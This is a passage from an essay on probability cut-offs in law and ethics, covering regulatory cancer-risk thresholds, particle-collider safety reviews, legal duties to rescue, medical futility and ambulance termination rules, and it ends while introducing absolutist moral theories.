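| Earthquakes (building codes) | No particular person: an earthquake strikes a place | One year | 1 in 475 |

The cancer figures are incremental probabilities, which count the cancer risk that the substance adds. The cut-offs had different effects. The EPA had to consider tightening an industry's emission standards if the risk was above the cut-off. It did not require anyone to clean up a waste site if the risk was below the cut-off, and OSHA did not regulate a workplace carcinogen if the risk was substantially below one in 1,000.

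The nuclear figure comes from a safety goal that the commission adopted in 1986, under which a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to a neighbour's risk of prompt death from other accidents. This works out to a risk of one in 2 million per year, whereas the cut-off for air pollutants is one in a million over a lifetime. Someone who lived beside a reactor for 75 years at that level would run a risk of about one in 27,000, nearly forty times the cut-off for air pollutants.

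Engineers use the flood and earthquake figures to decide which disasters to plan for, and then design the levee or building as if larger ones would never come. The figures do not measure anyone's chance of dying. For poisonous substances that do not cause cancer, regulators mostly used a verbal threshold. They took the highest dose that had no observed effect on animals, divided it by a safety factor, typically 100, and treated the result as reasonably certain to be harmless.

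Britain's Health and Safety Executive set two thresholds in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treated a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, as normally unacceptable, and a yearly risk below one in a million as "broadly acceptable". Between these levels, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, much as in Gilles's disproportionate-cost reading of negligence law. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) describes similar British limits for nuclear waste sites. The yearly risk to the most exposed group, typically a few people to a few hundred, had to stay below one in 100,000, and operators had to keep looking for improvements until it fell below one in a million.

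Britain's upper limit of one in 1,000 is an annual risk, whereas OSHA's figure of one in 1,000 covered a whole working life. A British worker at the upper limit for 45 years would have about a 4.4% chance of being killed.

### Benzene and two cosmetic dyes

OSHA's one-in-a-thousand figure comes from an example in a 1980 U.S. Supreme Court judgment. The agency had tried to cut the workplace limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to 1, and the Court struck the new limit down. Justice Stevens, in the lead opinion, held that OSHA first had to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a "significant" risk. He said this requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and gave two examples. If a drink of chlorinated water had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk clearly could not be significant. If regularly breathing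 petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act on it.

The examples use different units because one concerns a single drink and the other a habit. Someone who drinks water five times a day for seventy years has about 128,000 drinks. If each drink carries a one-in-a-billion risk of death, the lifetime risk is about one in 8,000, well above the EPA's cut-off. If 340 million people did the same, about 43,000 of them would die from it.

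The benzene evidence fell near the cut-off. Industry witnesses had estimated that exposure at existing levels would cause at most two deaths among 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year working life, that comes to at most fifteen deaths, or one worker in 2,000. OSHA refused to rely on this estimate and argued that, since nobody knew of a safe level, it should choose the most protective feasible limit. The Court rejected that policy but expressed no opinion on whether the evidence could have supported a finding of significant risk.

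Chief Justice Burger added that OSHA had inherent authority to decline to regulate de minimis risks. He cited *Alabama Power Co. v. Costle* (1979), in which Judge Leventhal of the federal appeals court in Washington had reasoned that agencies probably have implied authority to exempt trivial cases unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid".

In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit found the "Delaney clause" of a 1960 statute extraordinarily rigid. The clause barred the FDA from approving any colour additive found to "induce cancer in man or animal". Two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists put the lifetime risk to a person at most at one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in 9 million for the red. The FDA approved both, saying that in general it could exempt risks below one in a million.

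The judges agreed that the risks were trivial. They noted that a person would run a one-in-a-million lifetime risk by eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a mould poison, every 250 days, or by spending 1,000 minutes a year in Denver, where cosmic radiation is stronger than in Washington. They also accepted that the ban might make people less safe, because a manufacturer barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a one-in-20-million risk might switch to one that was poisonous in some other way and had a one-in-10-million risk. But the statute let the FDA weigh many factors for every danger except cancer. The committee that wrote it had considered and rejected an exception for minute amounts, so the court refused, "with some reluctance", to add one.

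Congress later made the exception itself for pesticides. The lawyer Jim Turner explains that the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 lifted the ban on certain cancer-causing residues in processed food and allowed a cancer risk of no more than one in a million from residues in both raw and processed food. The Act did not amend the Delaney clause for food additives. The clause for colours also survived, and the FDA relied on it in January 2025 when it withdrew approval of Red No. 3 in food.

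### One in a million, 340 million times

These cancer cut-offs all apply to individual risk, the probability that a particular person is harmed. Population risk is the expected number of people harmed, which is the individual risk multiplied by the number of people exposed. If each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States faced a one-in-a-million risk of death, the expected number of deaths would be about 340.

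Suppose the cut-off is a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of fatal cancer, and everyone in the country eats an additive that gives each of them a 0.9-in-a-million risk. The additive's risk is below the cut-off, but about 306 people die. Now suppose fifty people live near an old waste site that gives each of them a one-in-10,000 risk. That is a hundred times the cut-off, but the expected number of deaths is 0.005. An agency that looked only at individual risk would clean up the site and ignore the additive.

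Real cut-offs are a little better than this, because they usually apply to people with especially high exposure. If a heavy consumer's risk is 0.9 in a million and the average person's is a tenth of that, the additive kills about 31 people.

The test for individual risk stops a few people from carrying a heavy risk for everyone else's convenience, and the people beside the waste site have a complaint that no one who eats the additive has. That is a reason to limit large individual risks, but it doesn't show that small ones stop mattering when they are spread over a whole country. Some writers on risk have suggested ignoring harms that nobody could detect statistically, and four extra cancer deaths a year would certainly be hard to detect. Adler answers that the difficulty of detection is a problem for a court that has to establish what killed a particular person, but much less of one for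 a regulator trying to prevent deaths.

The dye case shows how easily the two measures can be confused. The Department of Justice, defending the FDA, argued that in all likelihood nobody would ever get cancer from the dyes. The arithmetic supports this for the orange dye. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans of the time had faced the one-in-19-billion risk, the expected number of cancers would have been about 0.013. The same calculation for the red dye gives 27 cancers, so the department's claim about that dye depends on its other argument, that the scientists had deliberately used assumptions that greatly overstated the risk.

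A cut-off on expected deaths would have its own problem, because manufacturers could evade it by dividing a risk among many products. If regulators ignored any product expected to kill fewer than one person, a manufacturer could replace the additive with 400 slightly different ones, each eaten in smaller amounts and expected to kill 0.77 people. Regulators would ignore all 400, though together they would still be expected to kill about 306 people.

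Weighing costs against benefits avoids both problems. At Adler's illustrative $6 million per life, sparing one person a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $6. The regulator should therefore ban the additive if replacing it would cost each consumer fifty cents over a lifetime, and leave it alone if replacing it would cost $50, whereas the cut-off gives the same answer in both cases.

### A shortcut for busy officials

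Adler allows cut-offs, if at all, only as an aid to real officials, who have limited mental capacity and are not always conscientious. Calculating expected value perfectly would require considering every possible history of the world under every policy. No human brain can store even one such history, so officials have to leave things out, and a cut-off is one way of deciding what to omit.

We can write down when this saves effort. Let a full analysis cost *F* and the screening test cost *S*, and let the test clear a share *q* of cases. Without the test, the agency spends *F* per case. With it, the agency spends *S* + (1 − *q*)*F*, ignoring the small cost of whatever simple rule applies to cleared cases. The test therefore saves effort when

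*S* < *qF*

Suppose that a full analysis costs $500,000, the test costs $50,000, and the test clears 60% of cases. The agency then saves an average of $250,000 per case. Suppose also that in one case in a thousand, the test clears a hazard that a full analysis would have stopped, and that stopping it would have produced a net gain of $1 billion. A widely eaten additive could easily be such a hazard. These mistakes cost an average of $1 million per case, four times what the agency saves.

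Adler doubts that officials can tell good cut-offs from bad ones. To judge whether using a cut-off is worthwhile in a particular case, an official has to know what the full analysis would have recommended, which means doing the analysis the cut-off was meant to avoid. Saving effort alone can't justify a cut-off, since tossing a coin would save even more.

He is also unpersuaded that cut-offs restrain unreliable officials. Supporters argue that an agency under pressure from industry could manipulate a cost-benefit analysis more easily than a fixed number. But somebody still has to calculate whether the risk is below one in a million. Experts regularly dispute such calculations, which are far harder to check than whether a car is going 55 miles per hour.

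The dye case supports Adler on the first point. Before the FDA claimed its exception, scientists had run elaborate animal tests and two quantitative risk assessments on the dyes. The D.C. Circuit remarked that applying the doctrine had taken extra resources. The court gave better reasons for such exceptions, which were that they spare people pointless burdens and avoid perverse substitutions. A cost-benefit analysis would also count these benefits.

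Probably the best reply to Adler is that the circularity he describes is much less of a problem for a policy than for a single decision. An agency that screens hundreds of chemicals can pick twenty of the cleared ones at random, analyse them fully, and see how often and how badly the cut-off went wrong. If the mistakes are rare and minor, it can keep the cut-off, and the work of checking is spread over all the cases. This approach seems right for cosmetic dyes, but it doesn't work for a danger that arises only once or one that would leave nobody alive to do the checking.

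### The collider reviews

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine for smashing gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might produce a "strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that would convert every nucleus it touched into the same matter until it had consumed the Earth. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to assess this and other disaster scenarios.

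*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, listed four things that would all have to be true for strange matter to cause a disaster: strange matter is stable in bulk, tiny pieces of it last long enough to pose a danger, those pieces carry negative charge (since nuclei repel positive charge), and the collider can make them. The physicists thought each of these unlikely. They added that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon's surface for billions of years without destroying the Moon. They relied mainly on the theory and declined to say what probability of disaster would be acceptable.

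In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) used the number of observed supernovae to limit the chance that RHIC would quickly destroy the Earth during its planned ten years. Cosmic rays also collide in open space, and any long-lived strangelets they made there would end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz derived an upper bound of 2 in 100 million and concluded that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

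A risk of 2 in 100 million is a fiftieth of one in a million, so it fell below the usual cut-off for risk to an individual. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, multiplied the risk by the world's population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a risk at the bound was at least as bad. De Rújula reportedly called this multiplication "absurd". Kent also applied the standard in the nuclear waste rules, which tolerated at most a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing about five people, or 0.000005 expected deaths a year. Dividing by six billion gives a yearly limit of about one in 10¹⁵ on the risk of killing everyone, before counting future generations.

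Individual and population risk also don't distinguish many separate deaths from a single catastrophe. If 340 million people each run an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, about 340 of them will die, almost certainly between 280 and 400. If there is instead a one-in-a-million chance that a single accident kills all 340 million, each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same, but almost certainly nobody dies. Kent thinks the second risk is at least as bad as the first, because sensible people are averse to gambling with huge losses.

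Kent cautioned that 120 is an upper limit. The observations show only that the risk is no higher than the bound, and if current physics is correct, the risk is exactly zero. This caution matters for the cost-benefit approach that Richard Posner took in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). According to Parson's *The Big One* (2007), Posner applied one simple framework to asteroids, accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. A column in The Harvard Crimson calculates that, for RHIC, a one-in-10-million chance of killing six billion people over a decade comes to 600 expected deaths, or 60 a year. At $6 million a life, a year of collisions would have to be worth more than $360 million. Like the Hand formula, this calculation sets no probability below which a risk can be ignored, but its result depends on the accuracy of the one-in-10-million estimate.

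Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, points out that the probability of an accelerator disaster differs from the odds in a lottery, where somebody eventually wins. If the laws of nature rule out dangerous strangelets, RHIC could run forever without harming anyone. The probability is a degree of belief about physics, like the probability that a trick coin is double-headed rather than double-tailed. It can still go into Posner's sum, but it would be a mistake to count the same 60 expected deaths for every year of operation, because each safe year is some evidence that dangerous strangelets are impossible.

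Posner also worried that the reviewers wanted the experiment to go ahead, and he proposed a federal board that could forbid projects that put human survival at undue risk. Kapusta thought the RHIC committee was fair because physicists enjoy attacking one another's calculations. Posner's worry is harder to dismiss for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. According to Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, all five members of the LHC's safety group came from CERN's own theory division.

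### When the estimate is wrong

Johnson also traces how the case for the LHC's safety changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might. A CERN report in 2003 said that any black holes would quickly evaporate, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory of evaporation cast doubt on it. A long paper in 2008 offered several new arguments for the LHC's safety. This history shows that confident arguments about new physics often need revision, though, as Johnson says, it doesn't show that the LHC was dangerous.

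Kent had already warned, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "alarmingly high" when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the proposition that the safety argument is sound. Then

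P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

A safety report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose that this probability is one in a billion, that the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the reported figure.

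One in 1,000 is not an especially pessimistic estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers would be retracted if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The supernova argument has about thirty steps, and even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the reasoning from the Earth's survival. Observers can only live on a planet that has survived, however dangerous the universe is. They corrected for this and still got a risk below one in a trillion per year.

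An unknown error could as easily lower a middling risk estimate as raise it, but the true risk can be much further above one in a billion than below it. Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that, with no mechanism in view, *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel. They also apply the argument to itself. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the reported one in a billion should stand, the average is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

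The weak point is P(*X* | not *A*), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flawed proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues similarly argue that the assumptions needed to defeat the argument from the Moon would not make dangerous strangelets more likely at RHIC. If each of their four conditions for disaster had a one-in-100 chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of disaster would be one in 100 million even without the evidence from the Moon or the stars. A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw in the astronomical argument would then add only one in 100 billion to the chance of disaster. But the four conditions all concern the same poorly understood matter, so they are probably not independent. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues calculate that if people would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000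 chance of being flawed, P(*X* | not *A*) would have to be below 0.15%, and they think a figure that low needs its own supporting argument.

The chance that a risk estimate is wrong matters more when the cut-off is lower. Suppose there was a one-in-1,000 chance that the scientists had made a serious mistake about the orange dye, in which case its true risk would be one in a million. Its overall risk would rise about twentyfold, from one in 19 billion to about one in a billion, but would still be a thousand times below the FDA's cut-off. If a flawed argument would leave a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster, meeting Kent's limit of one in 10¹⁵ would require the chance of a flaw to be below one in a trillion, and no single scientific argument is that reliable. Four arguments that each had a one-in-1,000 chance of failing would just reach that level, but only if they failed independently, and arguments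 about the same collider usually share some of their physics.

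## Rescue when success is unlikely

The cut-offs above apply to people and firms that create risks. Someone who comes across a stranger in danger has not created the danger, and the question for her is whether she still has to help if her help will probably fail.

### Where the law requires rescue

In common-law countries, a bystander usually has no legal duty to help a stranger, even if she is certain to succeed. In 1908 the American law professor James Barr Ames imagined someone walking over a bridge when a man falls into the water and cries out. The law did not require the walker to throw him a nearby rope, and Ames thought it should change. According to *Foundations of the Duty to Rescue* (Heyman 1994), judges have since created exceptions and recognized more special relationships in which one person must help another, but the general rule survives in both tort and criminal law.

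The rule can have shocking results. In Osterlind v. Hill, a 1928 Massachusetts case, a canoe owner rented a canoe to a very drunk customer. The canoe overturned, and the customer clung to it for about half an hour, calling loudly for help. The owner heard him and did nothing, and the court held that the owner was not liable for the death.

Vermont is an American exception. Its statute requires anyone who knows that another person is exposed to grave physical harm to give reasonable assistance, if she can do so without endangering herself or interfering with important duties to others. The duty does not apply if other people are already providing that assistance. This would probably excuse the late volunteer in the mountain search, whatever her chance of finding the hiker.

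Several European countries punish bystanders more severely. The French penal code, quoted in a ministerial reply that the Assemblée nationale published, provides for up to five years in prison and a €75,000 fine for anyone who deliberately fails to help a person in peril when they could have done so without risk to themselves or others. A bystander can help in person or by calling for help, and the courts require both if both are needed. Service-Public's *What is non-assistance to a person in danger?* (2026) adds that the danger must be imminent and the witness must be aware of it. In its example, a driver sees a woman trapped in her car in a fast, rising river. He must call the emergency services but does not have to go in after her.

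The German criminal code, in the English translation published by juris, requires people to help in accidents and emergencies when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of them. The maximum penalty for failing to help is a year in prison. The *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937), as published by droit-bilingue.ch, has a similar offence for failing to help someone in immediate danger of death. Neither provision sets a minimum chance of success for the duty to apply.

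### Hopeless attempts and uncertain dangers

An 83-year-old man fell in a bank in Essen and lay unconscious beside the cash machines. Four customers passed him, and the BBC's *Germans fined over man, 83, left to die in bank branch* reports that it took 20 minutes for him to receive first aid. He died a week later. According to Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue*, a medical report found that he would have died anyway. Three of the four customers, who said they had taken him for a homeless man asleep, still had to pay fines of €2,400 to €3,600. (The fourth was excused on medical grounds.)

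Germany's Federal Court of Justice explained the principle in a more extreme case, BGH (2020). A 19-year-old arrived at the house of his best friend, who said he had killed his own mother. She was lying on the floor under plastic bags. The visitor took out his phone to call a doctor, but the friend said it was too late. The visitor heard a bubbling noise that he couldn't place, then went to the basement for about an hour. The mother was still alive when he arrived, but a forensic expert testified that even a doctor who came immediately would not have started treatment.

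The lower court acquitted the visitor of failing to help because nobody could have saved the victim. The BGH set the acquittal aside and ordered a new trial. It held that people must give what help they can until the victim dies, even if hindsight shows that the help was useless and the death unavoidable from the start. The test is how a sensible observer would have judged the situation from the circumstances he could recognise.

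The relevant probability is therefore the degree of belief that a hypothetical sensible person would have had. If such a person would have given the mother a 5% chance, and the expert later puts it at zero, the visitor's duty depends on the 5%. If even the sensible person could tell that nothing would help, it is hard to see how help could be "necessary", but the judges did not have to decide that.

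In an earlier case, BGH (2015), the court did acquit a very drunk man who had watched another man kick their host to death. The trial court thought he should at least have fetched the neighbours. But the host might have died almost at once, and the law allows a bystander a moment of shock. On that version of events, he had too little time to do anything. The duty to help still applies when help will probably fail, but not when there is no time to give it.

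A potential rescuer may also be unsure whether there is any danger. French law punishes only people who know of the danger, which could reward those who avoid finding out. Judges have not let doctors escape liability this way. In a decision reproduced by Dalloz Étudiant, the court upheld the conviction of a doctor who had heard of symptoms that might have indicated a condition needing urgent treatment, but took a stopgap measure without examining the patient. In Cour de cassation (2009), France's highest court ruled that an on-call doctor could not plead ignorance of the danger when he had put himself in a position where he could not assess it. In another case, reproduced by CNAPE (1999), a lower court rejected the defendants' argument about causation as irrelevant to the offence.

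The law is therefore fairly demanding even when the chance of success is small, but only when helping is safe. The parliamentary question that prompted the French ministerial reply cited a survival rate of about 4% in life-threatening emergencies in public places as a reason to get more volunteers to the scene.

### One hundred failures in a row

Doctors have tried to say when a chance of success is too small to pursue. In *Medical Futility* (1990), Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen proposed that doctors should regard a treatment as futile if it had been useless in the last 100 cases, whether they knew of those cases from their own experience, from colleagues or from published data. They also counted treatment as futile if it merely kept a permanently unconscious patient alive, but that is a judgment about the value of the outcome rather than its probability.

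A run of 100 failures proves less than one might think. If a treatment works with probability *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. To find the largest success rate that is compatible with the failures at 95% confidence, we set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A treatment that has failed 100 times in a row could still save about three patients in 100, as Schneiderman and colleagues acknowledged. A treatment that saves one patient in 100 has about a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

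The 3% is an upper limit, and the best estimate is lower. Someone who initially considered every success rate equally likely would, after 100 failures, estimate the next patient's chance of success at 1 in 102. But at Adler's illustrative value of $6 million per life, even that chance is worth about $59,000, so it is strange to call a painless $500 treatment futile.

Using the *last* 100 cases creates a further problem, because a doctor who keeps watching for a run of 100 failures has many chances to see one. If a treatment saves one patient in 100, the first such run will be complete after about 173 patients on average. If she then stops using the treatment, she won't see any later successes that could change her mind.

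It takes 299 straight failures to rule out a success rate of 1% with 95% confidence, and about three million to rule out a rate of one in a million. Clinical experience therefore can't distinguish a tiny chance from none, and a doctor who claims that a treatment has no chance of success usually relies on a theory of how it works.

Robert Truog, Allan Brett and Joel Frader objected in *The Problem with Futility* (1992) that appeals to futility hide value judgments. This seems right when futility is defined numerically. A patient may think a 1% chance of going home is worth a week of unpleasant treatment, and doctors can't show that she is mistaken by counting past failures.

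### When crews and searchers stop

When someone's heart stops outside hospital and resuscitation is not working, ambulance crews must quickly decide whether to continue on the way to hospital or stop at the scene. Researchers have designed rules for this decision, commonly treating resuscitation as futile when the survival rate is below 1%. The basic rule recommends stopping if the crew did not see the heart stop, the heart has not restarted, and the defibrillator has given no shocks. An advanced version also requires that no bystander saw the collapse or attempted resuscitation.

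Laurie Morrison and colleagues tested the basic rule in Ontario in *Validation of a Rule for Termination of Resuscitation in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2006). Comilla Sasson and colleagues applied both rules to American records in *Prehospital Termination of Resuscitation in Cases of Refractory Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2008).

| Study | Rule | All patients | Rule recommended stopping | Survivors among these |
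|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison and colleagues | Basic | 1,240 | 776 | 4 (0.5%) |
| Sasson and colleagues | Basic | 5,505 | 2,592 | 5 (0.2%) |
| Sasson and colleagues | Advanced | 5,505 | 1,192 | 0 |

In the Canadian study, the rule recommended stopping for 776 patients, of whom four (0.5%) survived. But the whole study had only 41 survivors, so crews following the rule would have given up on about one in ten of them. The 0.5% is the relevant figure for a crew treating a patient who fits the rule, while the one in ten matters more to someone deciding whether a city should adopt it.

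Even with no survivors out of 1,192, the true survival rate could be as high as about one in 400, by the same calculation as for the 100 failures. Because the Canadian group's rate is based on only four survivors, its true rate could be slightly above 1%.

The 1% limit is hard to justify by the cost of an ambulance journey. A 0.5% chance of saving a life is worth about $30,000 at Adler's figure, and taking one patient to hospital normally costs much less. This assumes that survivors owe their lives to the journey and that they recover well, both of which are doubtful. A better justification is that ambulances speeding through traffic endanger their crews and other road users, and that a crew with a patient who will almost certainly die can't answer the next call. If the delay and the driving together add more than 0.5 percentage points to other people's risk of death, stopping saves more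 lives than continuing.

Rescue services at sea have no equivalent percentage. Under the 1979 international convention on maritime search and rescue, they must continue, when practicable, until all reasonable hope of rescuing survivors has passed. Coordinators using the international manual check whether they have searched all the assigned areas thoroughly, investigated every probable location, followed up all sources of information and rechecked the assumptions behind the search plan. They also consider how long people could survive at the water's temperature. Then they usually suspend the search, and they can resume it if new information arrives.

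These questions correspond to separate probabilities. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a life raft is in the search area, and aircraft have a 75% chance of spotting it if it is. The first search then has a 60% chance of finding it. If they find nothing, the chance that the raft is in the area falls to 50%, and an identical second search has a 37.5% chance of finding it. By then, however, the cold may have left only a 2% chance that anyone on board is alive, which makes the chance of saving someone 0.75%. Little "reasonable hope" of a rescue remains, even though the searchers are still quite likely to find the raft.

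### A button that almost never works

These limits might be justified for at least three reasons. The chance of success might be too small to matter, the burden of trying might outweigh it, or the same resources might save someone else. Real cases usually mix the three, so it helps to look at an artificial one.

A stranger is trapped in a room that is filling with water. A button outside has a one-in-a-million chance of opening the door. The button works only once, and nobody else needs it. Pressing it takes no effort and can't make things worse. A passer-by notices the stranger, reads the label on the button, and walks on.

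If small chances did not matter, the passer-by would do nothing wrong by not pressing the button. The textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress implies this. Millum and Wendler (2018), in *The Duty to Rescue and Randomized Controlled Trials Involving Serious Diseases*, quote its conditions for a duty to help a particular person, including that the action "(singly or in concert with others) has a high probability" of preventing the harm. The words in brackets would cover the late volunteer, who is part of a search with an 80% chance of success, but they don't cover pressing the button. Yet it seems clear that the passer-by should press it, for much the same reason that the ship's engineer should close a valve when doing so requires no sacrifice.

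Someone who believes in a threshold could reply that the passer-by has a reason to press the button but no duty. On this view, she would be silly not to press it, since she has no reason against doing so, but she would not wrong the stranger. David Miller, in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, takes a duty of rescue to be enforceable, so one test is whether anyone may make her press it. Threatening to throw her expensive camera into the sea would be excessive for a one-in-a-million chance, but pushing her finger onto the button would probably be fine. This suggests that she has a weak duty.

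Another reply is that we are really reacting to the passer-by's callousness. Millum and Wendler take seriously the idea that an attempt with very little chance of success can still show someone that he matters, but they add that there are many other ways to show respect. If showing concern were the whole point, the passer-by could wave sympathetically through the window instead of pressing the button, which would be absurd.

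A more serious objection is that the example leaves out what makes tiny chances difficult in practice, which is that people usually aren't told the odds. A real lever might be as likely to jam the door as to open it, and then the two chances cancel, as they do for the dropped pencil. Working out which chance is larger takes time and may not be worth the trouble. But this only shows that people often don't know whether a small chance is on balance favourable, and it doesn't excuse them when they do know.

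### How much a small chance can demand

The second explanation easily accounts for the button case. Pressing the button is worth $6 at Adler's figure, which is more than it costs. If the passer-by had to spend $10,000 to reach the button, she would be permitted to keep walking.

A case in The Philosophers' Magazine supports the same conclusion. A child is drowning in deep, turbulent water, and someone who dived in would have a 10% chance of saving the child and an 80% chance of dying. The risk of death gives a passer-by a good excuse for staying out, though a lifeguard might not have one. If the water were shallow and calm, a 10% chance of saving the child would easily justify getting one's clothes wet.

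However, the duty of rescue never required people to spend up to the full value of a life, even when success is certain. Singer's and Scanlon's principles, in their less demanding forms, limit the sacrifice. How this limit combines with a small chance is not obvious, and there are at least two possibilities. Let *C* be the most that someone must give up for a certain rescue, *V* the value of a life, and *p* the chance of success. She might owe

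the smaller of *C* and *pV*

or she might owe only

*pC*

Suppose *C* is $60,000, the price of the sports car that could stop the train, and *V* is $6 million. On the first formula, the owner must sacrifice the car whenever it has at least a 1% chance of saving the child. Below 1%, the probability, rather than the limit on sacrifice, determines how much the owner must give up, and that amount shrinks as the probability falls. This change could be mistaken for a threshold at about 1%. On the second formula, the required sacrifice shrinks as soon as the probability falls below 100%, and at 1% it is only $600.

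Many people would doubt that the owner must wreck his car for a 1% chance of success, which favours the second formula or something in between. But both formulas require the passer-by to press the button, since she must accept a cost of up to $6 under the first and up to six cents under the second.

People disagree about the limit on sacrifice, so it is difficult to be more precise. Rulli and Millum describe malaria researchers in Mali who discover that one of their subjects has a severe heart defect that nobody in the country can treat. If the duty covers only easy rescues, the researchers do not have to fly her abroad for surgery. If it can require giving up something as valuable as a sports car, perhaps they do. Until we know *C*, we can't apply either formula, even when the chance of success is high.

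Rescuers can also harm the people they are trying to help. Millum and Wendler note that a doctor who gives an untested drug may kill a patient who would have recovered, a risk that does not arise when someone wades into the pond to save a drowning child. They count this risk as a burden on the doctor as well as on the patient.

### Other people who need help

During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, some commentators argued that it was wrong to test experimental drugs against a control group that received only supportive care. Millum and Wendler ask whether withholding an unproven drug breaches the duty of rescue. They suppose that 60% of patients die without effective treatment, that an effective drug would halve this, and that a drug in the last stage of testing has a 50% chance of being effective. Giving a patient such a drug would therefore lower her expected risk of death by 15 percentage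 points. They think a doctor who had one patient and a drug that seemed safe in early tests would have to offer it.

A researcher with the same drug may not have to give it to the control group, because future patients need to know whether it works. Suppose treating a control group of 250 people would save 37.5 lives on average (0.15 × 250). If 25,000 people will catch the disease later, and a proper trial raises the chance that they receive an effective drug by ten percentage points, the trial would save 375 lives on average (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 25,000). The ten points and the group sizes are invented, but Millum and Wendler expect the future patients to be far more numerous in most real cases. The drug is just as likely to work as when the single doctor had it, so the probability of success can't be what ends the researcher's duty.

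They say that the chance of success must be "sufficiently high", but in their argument this is not a fixed threshold, because the required chance depends on what other people stand to lose. They imagine five more children drowning in a pond over the hill. If there is a 90% chance of saving the nearby child and still reaching the others in time, they think one should try to save all six. Trying saves 1 + 5*p* children on average, where *p* is the chance of reaching the others in time, and going straight over the hill saves five, so trying saves more whenever *p* is above 80%. With fifty children over the hill, *p* would have to be above 98%.

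Miller would resist part of this. He considers a passer-by who is hurrying to catch the weekly plane to run a famine relief operation, which will stall without him. Miller believes the passer-by must still stop for a drowning child, so on his view the duty is not simply to save the most lives. It arises because the child is close by and uniquely dependent on the rescuer, which the famine victims are not. He keeps the duty narrow so that it does not take over people's lives. Distance or the presence of other rescuers can remove someone from its scope, but low probability has no such role in his argument. He would also consider exceptions for remote rescuers, such as a drone operator who is the only person able to save someone, so moving the button to another country might not excuse the person beside it.

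This disagreement is less important for ambulance services, which have duties to everyone they serve. Rulli and Millum argue that an institution's duty covers only cost-effective rescues, since spending heavily on one person is unfair to others with a claim on the same resources. They also think firefighters shouldn't have to check a budget before answering a call, because society makes the spending decision when it funds the service. Similarly, an ambulance crew can follow a fixed stopping rule without working out who else might need the ambulance. Whoever writes the rule does have to consider those other patients, and a town whose ambulances usually stand idle has reason to set a lower cut-off than a city where patients are waiting.

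## Rights and contractualist accounts of small risks

Ambulance services and medical researchers can settle many hard cases by comparing the expected numbers of lives saved. Many moral theories rule out this method when it would let many small benefits outweigh a killing or an early death. These theories seem to need a probability threshold much more than the Hand formula does, because without one they forbid almost everything.

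### Absolute prohibitions under risk

An absolutist holds that certain kinds of act are wrong however much good they would do. Elizabeth Anscombe thought this about knowingly punishing an innocent person, and Kant about breaking a promise. Rules like these are clear enough when people know what kind of act they are performing, but they don't specify what to do about an act that only *might* be of the forbidden kind.

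Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to extend absolutist moral rules to risky acts. The first is to forbid any act that might break the rule, but then an absolutist about promises would never be permitted to do anything, since any act might break a promise she has forgotten. The second is to apply the rule only when she is certain that an act would break it, but people are hardly ever certain, so the rule would hardly ever apply. The third is to set a probability threshold, above which the rule forbids the act regardless of the consequences and below which enough good can justify it.

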